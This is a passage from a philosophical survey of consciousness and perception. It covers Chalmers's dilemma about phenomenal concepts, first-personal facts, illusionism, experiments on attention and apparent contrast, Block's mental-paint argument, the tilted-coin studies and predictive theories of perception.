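### Chalmers's dilemma

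Chalmers thinks that every account of this kind will run into the same trouble. He aims his argument at phenomenal concepts, but it applies to any psychological feature that is supposed to explain our epistemic situation, meaning which of our beliefs are true and how well justified they are. The argument asks whether a zombie would have the feature too. It doesn't assume that zombies are possible, only that people can coherently conceive of them, which most defenders of phenomenal concepts accept. With its steps spelled out, it runs:

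1. Either we can conceive of beings who are physically just like us but lack the feature, or we can't.
2. If we can, then physics doesn't explain why we have the feature.
3. If we can't, then the zombies we conceive of have the feature as well.
4. Zombies don't share our epistemic situation. Mary gains substantial knowledge when she sees red, and her zombie twin does not.
5. So if we can't conceive of beings like us without the feature, it doesn't explain our epistemic situation.
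6. So either physics doesn't explain the feature, or the feature doesn't explain our epistemic situation.

Papineau's quotation account illustrates this. Suppose an engineer builds a system that can put one of its own internal states into the frame "that state: ___". If the engineer replaces this state with one made of different material that does the same job, the system will go on exactly as before. It can register that it is in this state, but it doesn't seem to know anything about what the state is like in itself. If we instead stipulate that the state is a conscious experience of red, we would expect the system to know what seeing red is like, but we would have assumed consciousness from the start.

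Tye's acquaintance account faces the same choice. If acquaintance with red is only tracking red and being ready to use the information, then Mary's zombie twin becomes acquainted with red as soon as she leaves the black-and-white room. If acquaintance takes more than this, Tye has to explain the rest in physical terms. Transparency allowed him to treat red as a property of the tomato rather than of the mind, but it doesn't explain Mary's awareness of red.

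### What physicalists say in reply

Some physicalists reject the fourth step. They say that Zombie Mary does learn something when she sees red, though not about experience. She learns about some other state that plays the same part in her life as experience does in Mary's, and her beliefs about it are as true and as well justified as Mary's. Chalmers answers that when people think of zombies, they imagine beings with no inner life, not beings with a different one that is just as rich.

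Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet reply to Chalmers in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*. They think people will always be able to think that *this* feeling might have been absent, however much physical and functional information they have. If phenomenal concepts affect all our thinking about consciousness in this way, it isn't surprising that Mary's situation seems richer than her twin's. But a zombie would presumably say the same, so the reply will satisfy only people who don't already find the difference obvious.

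Murillo-Lara accepts that zombies don't share our situation but thinks that Chalmers misunderstands why. Zombies lack a kind of mental state that we have. If sharing our situation requires having all our mental states, then a zombie's failure to share it doesn't count against any particular account of our concepts. Similarly, a person with no money can't pay for lunch with a bank card, but this doesn't show that bank cards play no part in explaining how other people pay. This is a fair point against the claim that the feature explains nothing, but it doesn't help physicalists much, because they still have to explain physically the state that the zombie lacks.

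Physicalists can also reject the second step's assumption that an explanation has to rule out conceiving of things otherwise. If pain is a certain brain process, perhaps there is no more reason to ask why they go together than to ask why Mark Twain always went wherever Samuel Clemens did. Chalmers replies that anyone satisfied with this answer could have given it about pain from the start, without phenomenal concepts.

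Chalmers thinks the most reasonable response is to admit that there is a gap between physics and phenomenal concepts, and he doesn't claim that his argument refutes physicalism. The admission matters if the concepts were meant to give a neutral person a reason to become a physicalist, because they can't do that. It matters less to Perry's antecedent physicalist, who wants to know only whether Mary's story is a good reason to stop being one. This physicalist can say that if physicalism is true, people would have concepts like these and Mary would be surprised. That position is consistent, but it has to rest on other evidence for physicalism, such as the effects of brain processes on behaviour.

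### Facts that hold only from one point of view

On all the accounts so far, the facts are the same for everyone and only people's ways of knowing them differ. Robert Howell moves away from this in *The Ontology of Subjective Physicalism*. He thinks Mary's story shows that no objective theory can describe the world completely, but not that physicalism is false. Mary's experience could then be entirely physical and still have something about it that people can grasp only by having the experience.

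DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, consider a more radical view, on which some facts are first-personal. When Christian List looks at his computer, it is a fact for everyone that Christian is seeing a beige screen. On this view there is also the fact that I am seeing a beige screen, which holds from his perspective but not from his readers'.

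List (2023), in *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*, argues that first-personal facts don't reduce to impersonal ones. He represents a point of view with a pair (*w*, *p*), where *w* is a complete impersonal description of the world and *p* is someone's perspective on it. The pairs (*w*, Christian) and (*w*, John) share the same *w*, and so every impersonal fact, but they differ in who I am and what I am seeing. The impersonal facts therefore don't determine the first-personal ones. List (2023), in *The first-personal argument against physicalism*, adds that physical facts are impersonal, and concludes that some facts are not physical.

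A physicalist can accept the pairs but deny that they differ in their facts. Two hikers with identical maps can stand in different places and each truly say "I am here," meaning a different spot, but a third hiker who knows where both are isn't missing anything about the landscape. List thinks this leaves out the fact that I am one hiker and not the other. It is hard to see what could settle the disagreement, since both sides agree about everything either hiker would say.

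First-personal facts also conflict with some assumptions that most people make without noticing. If I am seeing a beige screen and you are not, then "I am seeing a beige screen" is a fact from my point of view and its opposite is a fact from yours. One coherent world can't contain both as they stand. DeBrota and List show that anyone who wants to avoid a contradiction has to give up at least one of five claims:

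| Claim to give up | What is left | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| There are first-personal facts | A world of impersonal facts, as in most theories of consciousness | It seems to leave out which of these people I am |
| Other people are conscious subjects too | Only my own first-personal facts | It makes one person the centre of reality |
| Facts hold absolutely | Facts that hold relative to a subject | Everyone can accept that something is so *relative to Christian*, so these facts no longer seem first-personal |
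| The world is coherent | One world made of fragments that conflict with one another | Logic and science both assume that the facts fit together |
| There is only one world | A separate subjective world for each subject | Someone has to explain how the worlds are related |

Chalmers's dualism belongs in the first row. It posits special properties but describes them impersonally, so it leaves out first-personal facts just as physicalism does. Someone could therefore believe in first-personal facts without believing in qualia, or the reverse.

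Part of the 2026 debate concerns interpretations of quantum mechanics that make facts relative to observers. DeBrota and List see a parallel between these interpretations and consciousness, but don't claim that either explains the other. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) argues that such theories bring science no closer to experience, because the laws relating one perspective to another are not stated from any perspective. Physicists have rules for getting from one observer's description to another's, but no known rule leads from a description of neurons to an experience.

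Relative facts must be relative to something, and Kit Fine worried that this would have to be a self that stands outside the world. *Reading Convivial Solipsism* (2026), which defends one of the observer-relative interpretations, says that Bob has a perspective only in the sense that statements of his experience should be judged from his standpoint. On this view, a perspective isn't an extra object that observers have. This avoids the need for a self outside the world, but Alice can agree with all of it, so it doesn't give us facts that only Bob can state.

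First-personal facts don't fit Mary's case very well. She already knew in her room that she was Mary, so she wasn't missing the fact that List thinks an impersonal description leaves out. When she sees a tomato, "I am seeing red" does become true from her standpoint, but she also learns what seeing tomatoes is like for other people, without having to occupy their standpoint. Her new knowledge therefore remains true when the perspective changes, whereas first-personal facts by definition do not.

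### Illusionism

Illusionists think there is nothing special for Mary to find. Keith Frankish, who gave the view its name in 2016, holds that introspection represents experiences as having simple, indescribable qualities that they don't have. When Mary sees a tomato, her brain goes into a new state, and her introspection misrepresents that state as having such a quality. She gains the abilities Lewis described and becomes strongly inclined to believe she has discovered something missing from her textbooks.

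Daniel Dennett, whose work influenced Frankish, denied that someone with *all* the physical knowledge would be surprised by red. He imagined a robot called RoboMary with black-and-white cameras for eyes. She works out what state colour cameras would put her in if she looked at a tomato, then puts herself into that state. Critics can accept that RoboMary now knows what it is like to see red, but she found out by getting into the state, not just by working out what it would be. People who think you have to have an experience to know what it is like would expect this.

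DeBrota and List raise the common objection that an illusion seems to need a conscious subject. Illusionists can reply that they mean only that introspection misrepresents, and a stuck fuel gauge can misrepresent without being conscious. This reply makes the view consistent, but a person in pain will find it hard to believe that the pain only seems to feel bad, since seeming to feel bad is already unpleasant.

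Illusionism also fits awkwardly with transparency. Harman and Tye agree with illusionists that there are no qualia, but they think introspection doesn't *seem* to reveal any. If they are right, people who look at a tomato aren't under an introspective illusion about their experience, and philosophers who believe in qualia are mistaken about what they found in introspection. Illusionism is more plausible for the awfulness of pain, which seems to belong to the experience, than for the redness of a tomato, which seems to belong to the tomato.

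### Tye's fundamental element

By 2021 Tye no longer thought that a physical account of the usual kind was enough. In *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, he argues that an experience may be faint or confused, but a creature either has some experience or has none, with no halfway point. The brain properties that materialists identify with consciousness have borderline cases. For instance, information can be more or less ready to influence a creature's thinking, and no single neuron makes the difference between its being ready and not. Tye concludes that consciousness can't be one of these properties.

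Tye proposes that consciousness includes a fundamental element, which he calls consciousness*. In his view, this element has no borderline cases, and it didn't appear during evolution, because the smallest particles of matter already have it. Brains add structure and representation. Tye is still a representationalist about what makes experiences differ from one another.

The argument depends on whether consciousness has sharp boundaries. People waking from an anaesthetic may go through a stage at which it isn't definitely true or false that they are having an experience. Such a stage is hard to imagine. But whenever we try to imagine what an experience is like, we imagine a definite experience, so we would probably fail to imagine a borderline case even if such cases existed.

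Tye has conceded a special property, consciousness*, though not one that Jackson or Block wanted. If he is right, everything physical has it, so it isn't private. It is the same in seeing red and seeing green, like the awareness that Moore thought was common to sensations of blue and green. So it can't be what Mary discovers, and she still gains only acquaintance with red. Tye can now say that zombies would lack consciousness* and so could never be acquainted with a colour. But he must then accept the first half of Chalmers's dilemma. Red is a public property of tomatoes, but on Tye's later view, physics as we know it doesn't fully explain how anyone becomes conscious of it.

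## Experiments and brain models, 2004–2026

For most of its history, the dispute about transparency depended on philosophers' reports of what they found when they attended to their own experience. Since 2004 philosophers have also argued from laboratory experiments. These measure things like which of two patches people choose and how quickly, so drawing a conclusion about what an experience is like takes further argument.

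### Attention and apparent contrast

William James and the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz thought that attending to something makes the experience of it more intense, while Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental psychology, denied this. Carrasco, Ling and Read (2004) tested the question with striped patches. A patch's contrast is the difference in brightness between its lightest and darkest parts, divided by the sum of the two brightnesses, so a patch with brightnesses of 61 and 39 units has a contrast of 22%.

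Observers looked at a point in the middle of a screen. A black dot flashed for 67 milliseconds, either at that point or just above where a patch was about to appear. After another 53 milliseconds, two patches appeared for 40 milliseconds, one on each side of the point. Each patch tilted to the left or the right, and observers reported the tilt of whichever patch looked higher in contrast. Observers were therefore thinking about tilt, but the experimenters wanted to know which patch they had chosen. The dot gave no clue to contrast or tilt, but a sudden flash attracts attention automatically, and the patches vanished before anyone could move their eyes to them.

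The observers were 69 people who did not know the purpose of the study and three trained members of the laboratory. Each completed about 2,000 trials in an experiment. With the finer of two stripe patterns, Carrasco and colleagues found these effects:

| Actual contrast of the cued patch | Contrast it appeared to have |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | 6% |
| 6% | 8.5% |
| 16% | 22% |
| 22% | 28% |

Two kinds of control experiment count against the idea that the dot just made people more inclined to choose the patch on its side. When half a second passed between the dot and the patches, long enough for this kind of attention to fade, the effect disappeared. And when observers had to say which patch looked *lower* in contrast, they chose the cued patch less often, whereas a simple preference for the dot's side would have made them choose it more often.

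Prinzmetal, Long and Leonhardt replicated the original effect but proposed that a subtler bias caused it. When patches are almost too faint to see, a cue may lead people to believe that something appeared beside it. In their experiments, the effect disappeared at higher contrasts, and a dot shown after the patches had as much effect as one shown before them. The instruction to choose the lower contrast doesn't rule out this kind of bias, since people who think they saw a patch on only one side will choose the empty side. But contrasts in that control ranged from 6% to 79%, and most patches in that range are easy to see. The two laboratories therefore disagree about what happens when the patches are clearly visible.

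Zhang, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Transient Attention Does Change the Appearance*, used a better control. They told people whether to report the higher or the lower contrast only after the patches had disappeared, so nobody could prepare a response. Attention still changed the results, making a patch with 22% contrast look like one with about 27%, and a patch with 60% contrast look like one with about 52%. A general tendency to choose the cued side would not explain this reversal. The reversal also means that attention doesn't simply increase the apparent contrast of whatever people attend to.

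Block cites two other studies as evidence that attention's effect on apparent contrast occurs in perception and not just in people's decisions. After someone stares at a tilted grating, a vertical one looks slightly tilted the other way, and this after-effect is stronger when the tilted grating has higher contrast. Sam Ling and Carrasco found in 2006 that attending to a grating at 70% contrast strengthened the after-effect as much as raising its contrast to between 81% and 84%. In 2009 Viola Störmer and colleagues used a sound to attract attention and obtained a slightly smaller shift in apparent contrast than Carrasco's team. The larger the shift, the more activity they recorded in early visual areas.

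A perceptual effect could still be partly unconscious. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* describes a computer network that reproduces the shift. The network treated a cued patch with a contrast of 0.09 as equal to an uncued standard patch with a contrast of 0.10. Its choices can be explained without supposing that it has experiences. People's choices are better evidence of a difference in experience, because people can also say how the patches look, but the pattern of choices alone does not establish one.

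### Block's argument for mental paint

Block thinks the effect is conscious, and points out that readers can see it for themselves on a printed page. He uses it to argue that what an experience represents does not fix its phenomenal character. Suppose you look at a point midway between a 22% patch on the left and a 28% patch on the right. If you attend to the point, the left patch looks lower in contrast than the right one. If you attend to the left patch without moving your eyes, the two look equal. Block then sets aside the comparison and asks about your experience of the left patch alone:

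1. The left patch looks different in contrast when you attend to it and when you attend to the point.
2. Neither experience of the left patch is an illusion.
3. If the two experiences represented different exact contrasts, at least one of them would be an illusion.
4. So if they differ in the contrast they represent, they represent ranges that both include 22%, such as 16–28% and 22–34%.
5. The patch looks to have a more definite contrast than such a range.
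6. So the contrast that the experience represents does not fix how the patch looks.

The argument is also a problem for naive realism. The patch, your eyes and your position are the same in both cases, so a naive realist can't explain the difference in how the patch looks by anything in front of you. They could say that your relation to the patch is more attentive in one case. Block replies that the patch looks higher in *contrast*, not just more attended to. He gives the same reply to people who think attention only makes the patch more salient, since other experiments suggest that attended things also look bigger and faster.

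For the second step, Block compares contrast to loudness. Two sounds of the same intensity can differ in loudness because one lasts longer or has a different pitch, without anyone mishearing them. He also argues that no way of distributing attention is the correct one. Attention affects processing across much of the visual field, and talking on the phone leaves less attention for seeing. If only full attention gave accurate experiences, people on the phone would never see anything accurately.

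This shows that it would be arbitrary to pick one distribution of attention as the standard. But it doesn't follow that two different exact readings can both be right. Suppose a kitchen scale reads 500 grams for a bag of flour in a cold room and 506 grams for the same bag in a warm one. There may be no correct temperature for a kitchen, but the bag can't weigh both amounts. Some experimenters describe similar effects as illusions. *Attention biases the appearance of rapidly alternating stimuli* (Ishaq and Goddard, 2026) reports that when two colours rapidly alternated in one place, people had an illusory impression that the colour more likely to capture attention was present for more of the time.

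Block would answer that a visual state gets its content from how it works in normal, accurate perception. Since attention is always shifting in such perception, the same state will occur in response to a range of contrasts, so it can represent only a range. This is plausible if his view of content is right, but then the argument depends on the fifth step.

Block supports this step by pointing out that a patch can look sharp and definite, and that people can notice contrast differences of about two percentage points, so a range of 22–34% would cover several looks that people can tell apart. A representationalist can reply that vision is often more precise about comparisons than about single things. Someone can see that one stick is slightly longer than another without seeing exactly how long either is, and neither stick looks fuzzy. Similarly, an experience might represent the contrast of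 each patch roughly but the difference between them precisely. I think this reply is promising, but representationalists still have to show that a difference between two overlapping ranges is enough to explain how different the single patch looks.

*Against Block on Attention and Mental Paint* argues instead that Block's dilemma arises for anyone who accepts that attention alters appearance in this way. Block also has to explain how one patch can appear to have two different contrasts when both appearances are correct. He says that the two experiences present the patch through different mental paint, but this explains why they differ more easily than it explains why both are correct.

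Watzl, in *Can Representationism Explain How Attention Affects Appearances?*, compares Block's argument to the inverted spectrum. In both, experiences seem to vary in phenomenal character without any reason to call one variant accurate and another inaccurate. Watzl considers Block's version an improvement on the older versions. One clear advantage is that people can shift their attention at will, whereas no one has ever found a person with an inverted spectrum.

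Even if the argument succeeds, it does not refute the transparency thesis. Block accepts that the contrast seems to belong to the patch, and he relies on this in his reply to people who appeal to salience. But he also reports that when he shifts his attention, nothing in the world seems to change. James noticed this too, and thought that people attribute such changes to their attention. If people notice the change as a change in their own seeing, it counts against ultra-strong transparency for the same reason that blur does. But Block's report is introspective, and he knows of no experiment that has tested it.

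### Can attention turn inward?

In *The transparency of experience and the neuroscience of attention*, Weksler, Jacobson and Bronfman use research on attention to defend transparency, without running a new experiment. They ask whether anything that neuroscientists call attention could be directed at mental paint.

For simplicity, they imagine that a single neuron underlies a person's experience of the white petals of an almond tree. The neuron represents white because it normally fires rapidly in response to white things. According to people who believe in mental paint, the firing by itself determines what the experience is like. Neuroscientists have found several things that attention does to neurons, and Weksler and colleagues argue that none of them would single out the paint:

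| What attention does | Example | Why it can't single out the paint |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks the area a neuron responds to | A neuron fires 35 times a second when its area includes a vertical and a horizontal line, and 60 times when it includes only the vertical one | The area belongs to the neuron as a whole |
| Strengthens the signal compared with the noise | Firing in response to a preferred line rises from 40 to 57 times a second, while background firing stays at about 18 | Only a response to something outside counts as signal |
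| Slows the loss of information | People remember a colour better if a cue marks its place after it disappears | Preserving the content means preserving the firing |
| Suppresses distractions | People classify a written name while ignoring the face behind it | Weakening the content means weakening the firing |
| Allocates energy and other resources | Active neurons compete for a limited supply | The neuron has no separate supply for its paint |

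In every case, the brain would have to do the same thing to the same neuron to attend to the white of the petals as to attend to the paint. So if these processes could direct attention to the paint, people would already be attending to it whenever they attended to the petals. But Block, Kind and Loar think people usually attend only to the petals and have to do something different to attend to the paint.

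Weksler and colleagues argue that people can't attend to mental paint just by thinking about it, because thinking can't replace sensory attention. If you stare at a cross while three small pictures stand close together off to one side, you may be unable to identify the middle one, however hard you think about it. They also reject the idea that people perceive their experiences through an inner sense. Such a sense would sometimes be inaccurate, they argue, so someone looking at a burgundy backpack could seem to have an experience with a brown quality while also seeming to have an experience of burgundy, which they find incoherent. This is certainly odd, but a believer in inner sense could say that people make such mistakes briefly and don't notice the conflict.

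The main weakness of the argument is that what someone attends to may depend on more than which neurons the brain boosts. A person can turn up a radio to follow the news or to check whether the loudspeaker crackles. The radio gets louder in both cases, but the listener uses the sound differently and so attends to different things. Weksler and colleagues can answer that thought alone can't pick out a feature that the senses haven't already highlighted. But the crackle is already part of the louder sound, and on their opponents' view the paint is already part of the stronger signal.

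The argument also does not count against strong transparency. Someone who holds this view can agree that there is only one act of attention and say that it takes in both the white of the petals and a quality of the experience. Weksler and colleagues acknowledge that a critic could reject their assumption that people typically attend only to what their experience represents, and they do not claim to have refuted mental paint or established representationalism. Their argument is best understood as a challenge to weak transparency: anyone who thinks people can attend to an experience apart from its objects should explain what the brain does differently when people do so.

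### The tilted coin

A round coin facing you directly projects a circle. If the coin turns around its vertical diameter, the outline stays the same height but gets narrower. Its width is roughly its height multiplied by the cosine of the angle of turn, which is about 71% of its height at 45 degrees and 50% at 60 degrees.

Philosophers disagree about whether a coin seen at an angle looks elliptical. Morales writes in *Philosophy of Perception in the Laboratory* that Locke thought people see a flat oval and judge that the object is round. A. D. Smith and Eric Schwitzgebel say the coin just looks round. Others, including Peacocke, think it looks round in one way and elliptical in another.

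Morales, Axel Bax and Chaz Firestone published nine experiments on the question in 2020 and a tenth in 2021. In the basic version, people saw two coins and had to find the truly elliptical one as quickly as possible. The other coin was round, and it either faced the viewer or was turned so that it projected an ellipse. The experimenters reasoned that things that look alike are hard to tell apart. For instance, it takes longer to find a red book among orange books than among green ones. So if a turned coin looks elliptical in some way, it should slow the search for the real ellipse.

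The experimenters found this kind of delay in all ten experiments, some of which used squares and trapezoids. In one experiment, people had to look at the coins for a full second before answering. Others used laser-cut wooden coins, which stayed in front of people for almost half an hour. Everyone in those experiments had first identified the shapes perfectly without time pressure. Morales concludes that people experience both the coin's real shape and its shape from their point of view.

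Burge and Burge (2022), in *Shape, perspective, and what is and is not perceived*, argue that the experiments don't support any conclusion about perspective. They make three main criticisms:

- **People also made more mistakes with the turned coin.** In the first experiment, they were right 94.6% of the time when the round coin was turned and 98.5% of the time when it faced them. In the ninth, which used real coins, the figures were 97.2% and 98.4%.
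- **Turning a coin changes more than its outline.** Its edge becomes visible, for example, and its shading changes. If the experimenters had removed every such difference, nobody could have told a turned round coin from an ellipse.
- **The remaining cues are less reliable.** When the round coin faces the viewer, its outline is enough to distinguish it from the ellipse. When it is turned, people have to rely on things like shading, which could slow them down even if the two coins did not look alike.

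In *Empirical Evidence for Perspectival Similarity*, Morales and Firestone answer that if two things look alike, people should be both slower and less accurate at telling them apart. They also point out that a visible edge gives people another way to distinguish the coins, so it should have made the search easier. Both replies are convincing. Morales and Firestone consider the third criticism the strongest, and answer it with the experiments that gave people extra time or showed them real coins in good conditions. These experiments make it unlikely that people were slow only because they hadn't worked out the shapes. But the outlines still matched, so a person who relies partly on outlines would be slower even with plenty of other information.

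The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Burge and Burge accept that people are commonly aware of an elliptical shape when they look at a round plate from an angle. They say people *sense* this shape without perceiving it, because they think perception represents things in the environment and not the image on the retina. Morales and Firestone say their claim is only that circles seen at an angle share some aspect of their appearance with real ellipses.

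A more serious problem is that slower searches might not reflect conscious appearance at all. Henke and Weksler (2024), in *(Un)conscious Perspectival Shape and Attention Guidance in Visual Search*, point out that the visual system selects likely targets before a person examines them one by one. Someone looking for a green letter, for example, can ignore most letters of other colors. An unconscious process might use projected outlines in the same way, ruling out a round coin that faces the viewer but not one that is turned, and leaving the person to check both the turned coin and the target.

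Henke and Weksler support this with experiments by Ulrich Ansorge and Odmar Neumann, who flashed a shape and then hid it from awareness by quickly showing something else. The unseen shape sped up the search for a target when it appeared where the target was about to appear, and slowed the search when it appeared elsewhere, but only if the shape was relevant to what the person was looking for.

This is a good reason not to infer how a coin looks from search times alone, but it explains some of the experiments better than others. Someone who has looked at two coins for a second has had time to examine both, so it isn't obvious why unconscious selection at the start should still delay their answer. In a commentary published with Morales's essay, Jonathan Cohen makes the more general point that a response time includes every step from seeing the coins to pressing a key. The delay might arise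 after perception, or involve representations that never become conscious.

The outline a coin projects towards a place is a fact about the coin and that place, as Harman said about the apparent size of Peacocke's trees. Someone who attends to this outline may not be attending to anything in their own mind. So even if the coin does look elliptical in some way, this is not evidence of mental paint.

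### Meditation

In *Being No One* (2003), Metzinger calls a conscious state transparent if introspection gives the person access to its content but not to the vehicle that carries it. The more someone can attend to the earlier stages of processing that produced a state, the less transparent, or more *opaque*, it is. A lucid dream is an example of opacity, because the dreamer is aware that it is a dream.

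Harman and Tye could accept much of this as a description of ordinary seeing. But if transparency comes in degrees, people might be able to reduce it with practice. Victor Lange and Thor Grünbaum develop this suggestion in *Transparency and the Mindfulness Opacity Hypothesis* (2024), where they defend the hypothesis that people skilled at mindfulness can notice their experiences *as* experiences. They draw on research in clinical psychology and cognitive science and respond to philosophical objections, but they do not report their own experiment comparing meditators with other people.

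The hypothesis is easiest to accept for thoughts. Someone worried about losing their job usually thinks about the job. With practice, they may notice that they are having a worried thought and be less inclined to believe it. Psychologists call this decentring, and some therapies teach it. But a defender of transparency can say that the person has only become aware *that* they are worrying. Also, Harman and Tye's best examples concern seeing, and a change in how people relate to their worries may not extend to how they experience colours.

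A meditator listening to a bell might report noticing the hearing as well as the sound. They may have found the awareness that Moore thought people could find if they knew to look for it, or they may be holding the thought "I am hearing a bell" steadily in mind while attending to the bell. Training probably makes people better at both, and it also teaches them how to describe what they find. Someone whose teacher has told them to observe their hearing may well report that they observe it.

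A useful experiment would change something about how people perceive without changing what they seem to perceive, and test whether meditators detect the change better than others. Meditators would have to report more than that they are hearing or seeing, and the experimenter could check whether they were right. The lack of such a result doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it makes reports from meditation weaker evidence against transparency than blur is, since most people can tell a blurred view from a view of something fuzzy without training.

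### Do people see only the brain's model?

According to predictive theories, the brain maintains a model of what is probably causing the signals it receives, rather than building up an experience from those signals. It uses the model to predict the signals and adjusts the model when the predictions are wrong. The more reliable it takes the signals to be, the more it adjusts. Suppose the brain expects a cup to be 60 centimetres away, the eyes indicate 50, and the brain treats the eyes as three times as reliable as its expectation. A weighted average gives (60 + 3 × 50) ÷ 4, or 52.5 centimetres.

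The neuroscientist Anil Seth calls perception a "controlled hallucination" in *Being You* (2021), meaning that the brain generates the experience, as it does in hallucination, but signals from the senses keep it in line with the world. Chris Frith goes further in *Making Up the Mind* (2007), saying that we perceive our brain's model of the world, which would mean that someone looking at a tree sees only a model of it.

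The argument for this conclusion usually runs:

1. The brain produces perception by means of a model.
2. How things look to people depends on what the model contains.
3. So people perceive the model and not the world.

The conclusion does not follow. A photograph of a bridge depends on the state of the camera's sensor, but it is still a photograph of the bridge. Likewise, the brain needs a model to estimate that the cup is 52.5 centimetres away, but the estimate is about the cup, so someone who reaches for it and misses has misjudged the cup's distance.

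"The brain's model" can mean either the brain activity that represents something (the vehicle) or what that activity represents (the content). If it means the vehicle, the conclusion is false in the ordinary sense of "see", since people don't see their own brain activity. If it means the content, such as a cup at a certain distance, then saying that a person perceives it may only be a misleading way of saying that the cup looks to them to be at that distance.

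Indirect realism also faces a possible regress. If people can perceive a cup only by perceiving a model of it, and all perception works this way, they can perceive the model only by perceiving a model of the model, and so on. An indirect realist can avoid the regress by saying that people are aware of the model more directly. But predictive theories do not describe this more direct awareness, so the indirect realist needs a separate argument for it.

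In the hollow-mask illusion, a hollow mask of a face often looks as if it bulges outwards. A predictive theorist can explain this by the brain's strong expectation that faces are convex, but the thing that looks convex is still the mask. The philosopher Andy Clark accepts a predictive theory in *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016) but thinks that prediction puts people in touch with the world. He suggests that instead of calling perception controlled hallucination, we might call hallucination uncontrolled perception.

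Researchers also disagree about how much the brain's expectations affect the way things look. Linton (2025) describes a demonstration in which changing the surroundings of a coloured patch changes how people interpret the patch but, in his view, not how it looks. He concludes that people allow for lighting in their understanding of what they see, not in their visual experience. Many vision scientists would disagree, and the demonstration depends on viewers agreeing with Linton about how the patch looks. If he is right, the model that guides people's judgements contains much that never enters their visual experience.

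An indirect realist can still use predictive theories in a stronger argument, based on hallucination:

1. The brain produces perception and hallucination by the same kind of process, and they differ mainly in how much the senses control it.
2. So perception and hallucination are the same fundamental kind of experience.
3. Someone who hallucinates a green tree is directly aware of something green.
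4. Nothing outside that person is the green thing, so it must be something inner.
5. So people who see a tree are also directly aware of something inner.

This argument doesn't confuse what produces perception with what people perceive, and research on the brain can support its first step. Naive realists reject the second step, as they do in the argument from hallucination against their view. Representationalists can accept it but reject the third, because they think a brain can represent something green when nothing green exists.

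The third step is a version of the old inference that because an oar in water looks bent, the person looking at it must be aware of something that really is bent. Indirect realists can defend this step by asking what else could explain why green seems so vividly present to someone who is hallucinating. That is a reasonable question, and Tye's answer, that the person is aware of a property that nothing there has, is not obviously better than theirs. Predictive theories can't settle the dispute. They explain how the brain comes to represent a green tree when there isn't one, and both sides can accept that explanation while disagreeing about whether anything green is there for the person to be aware of.
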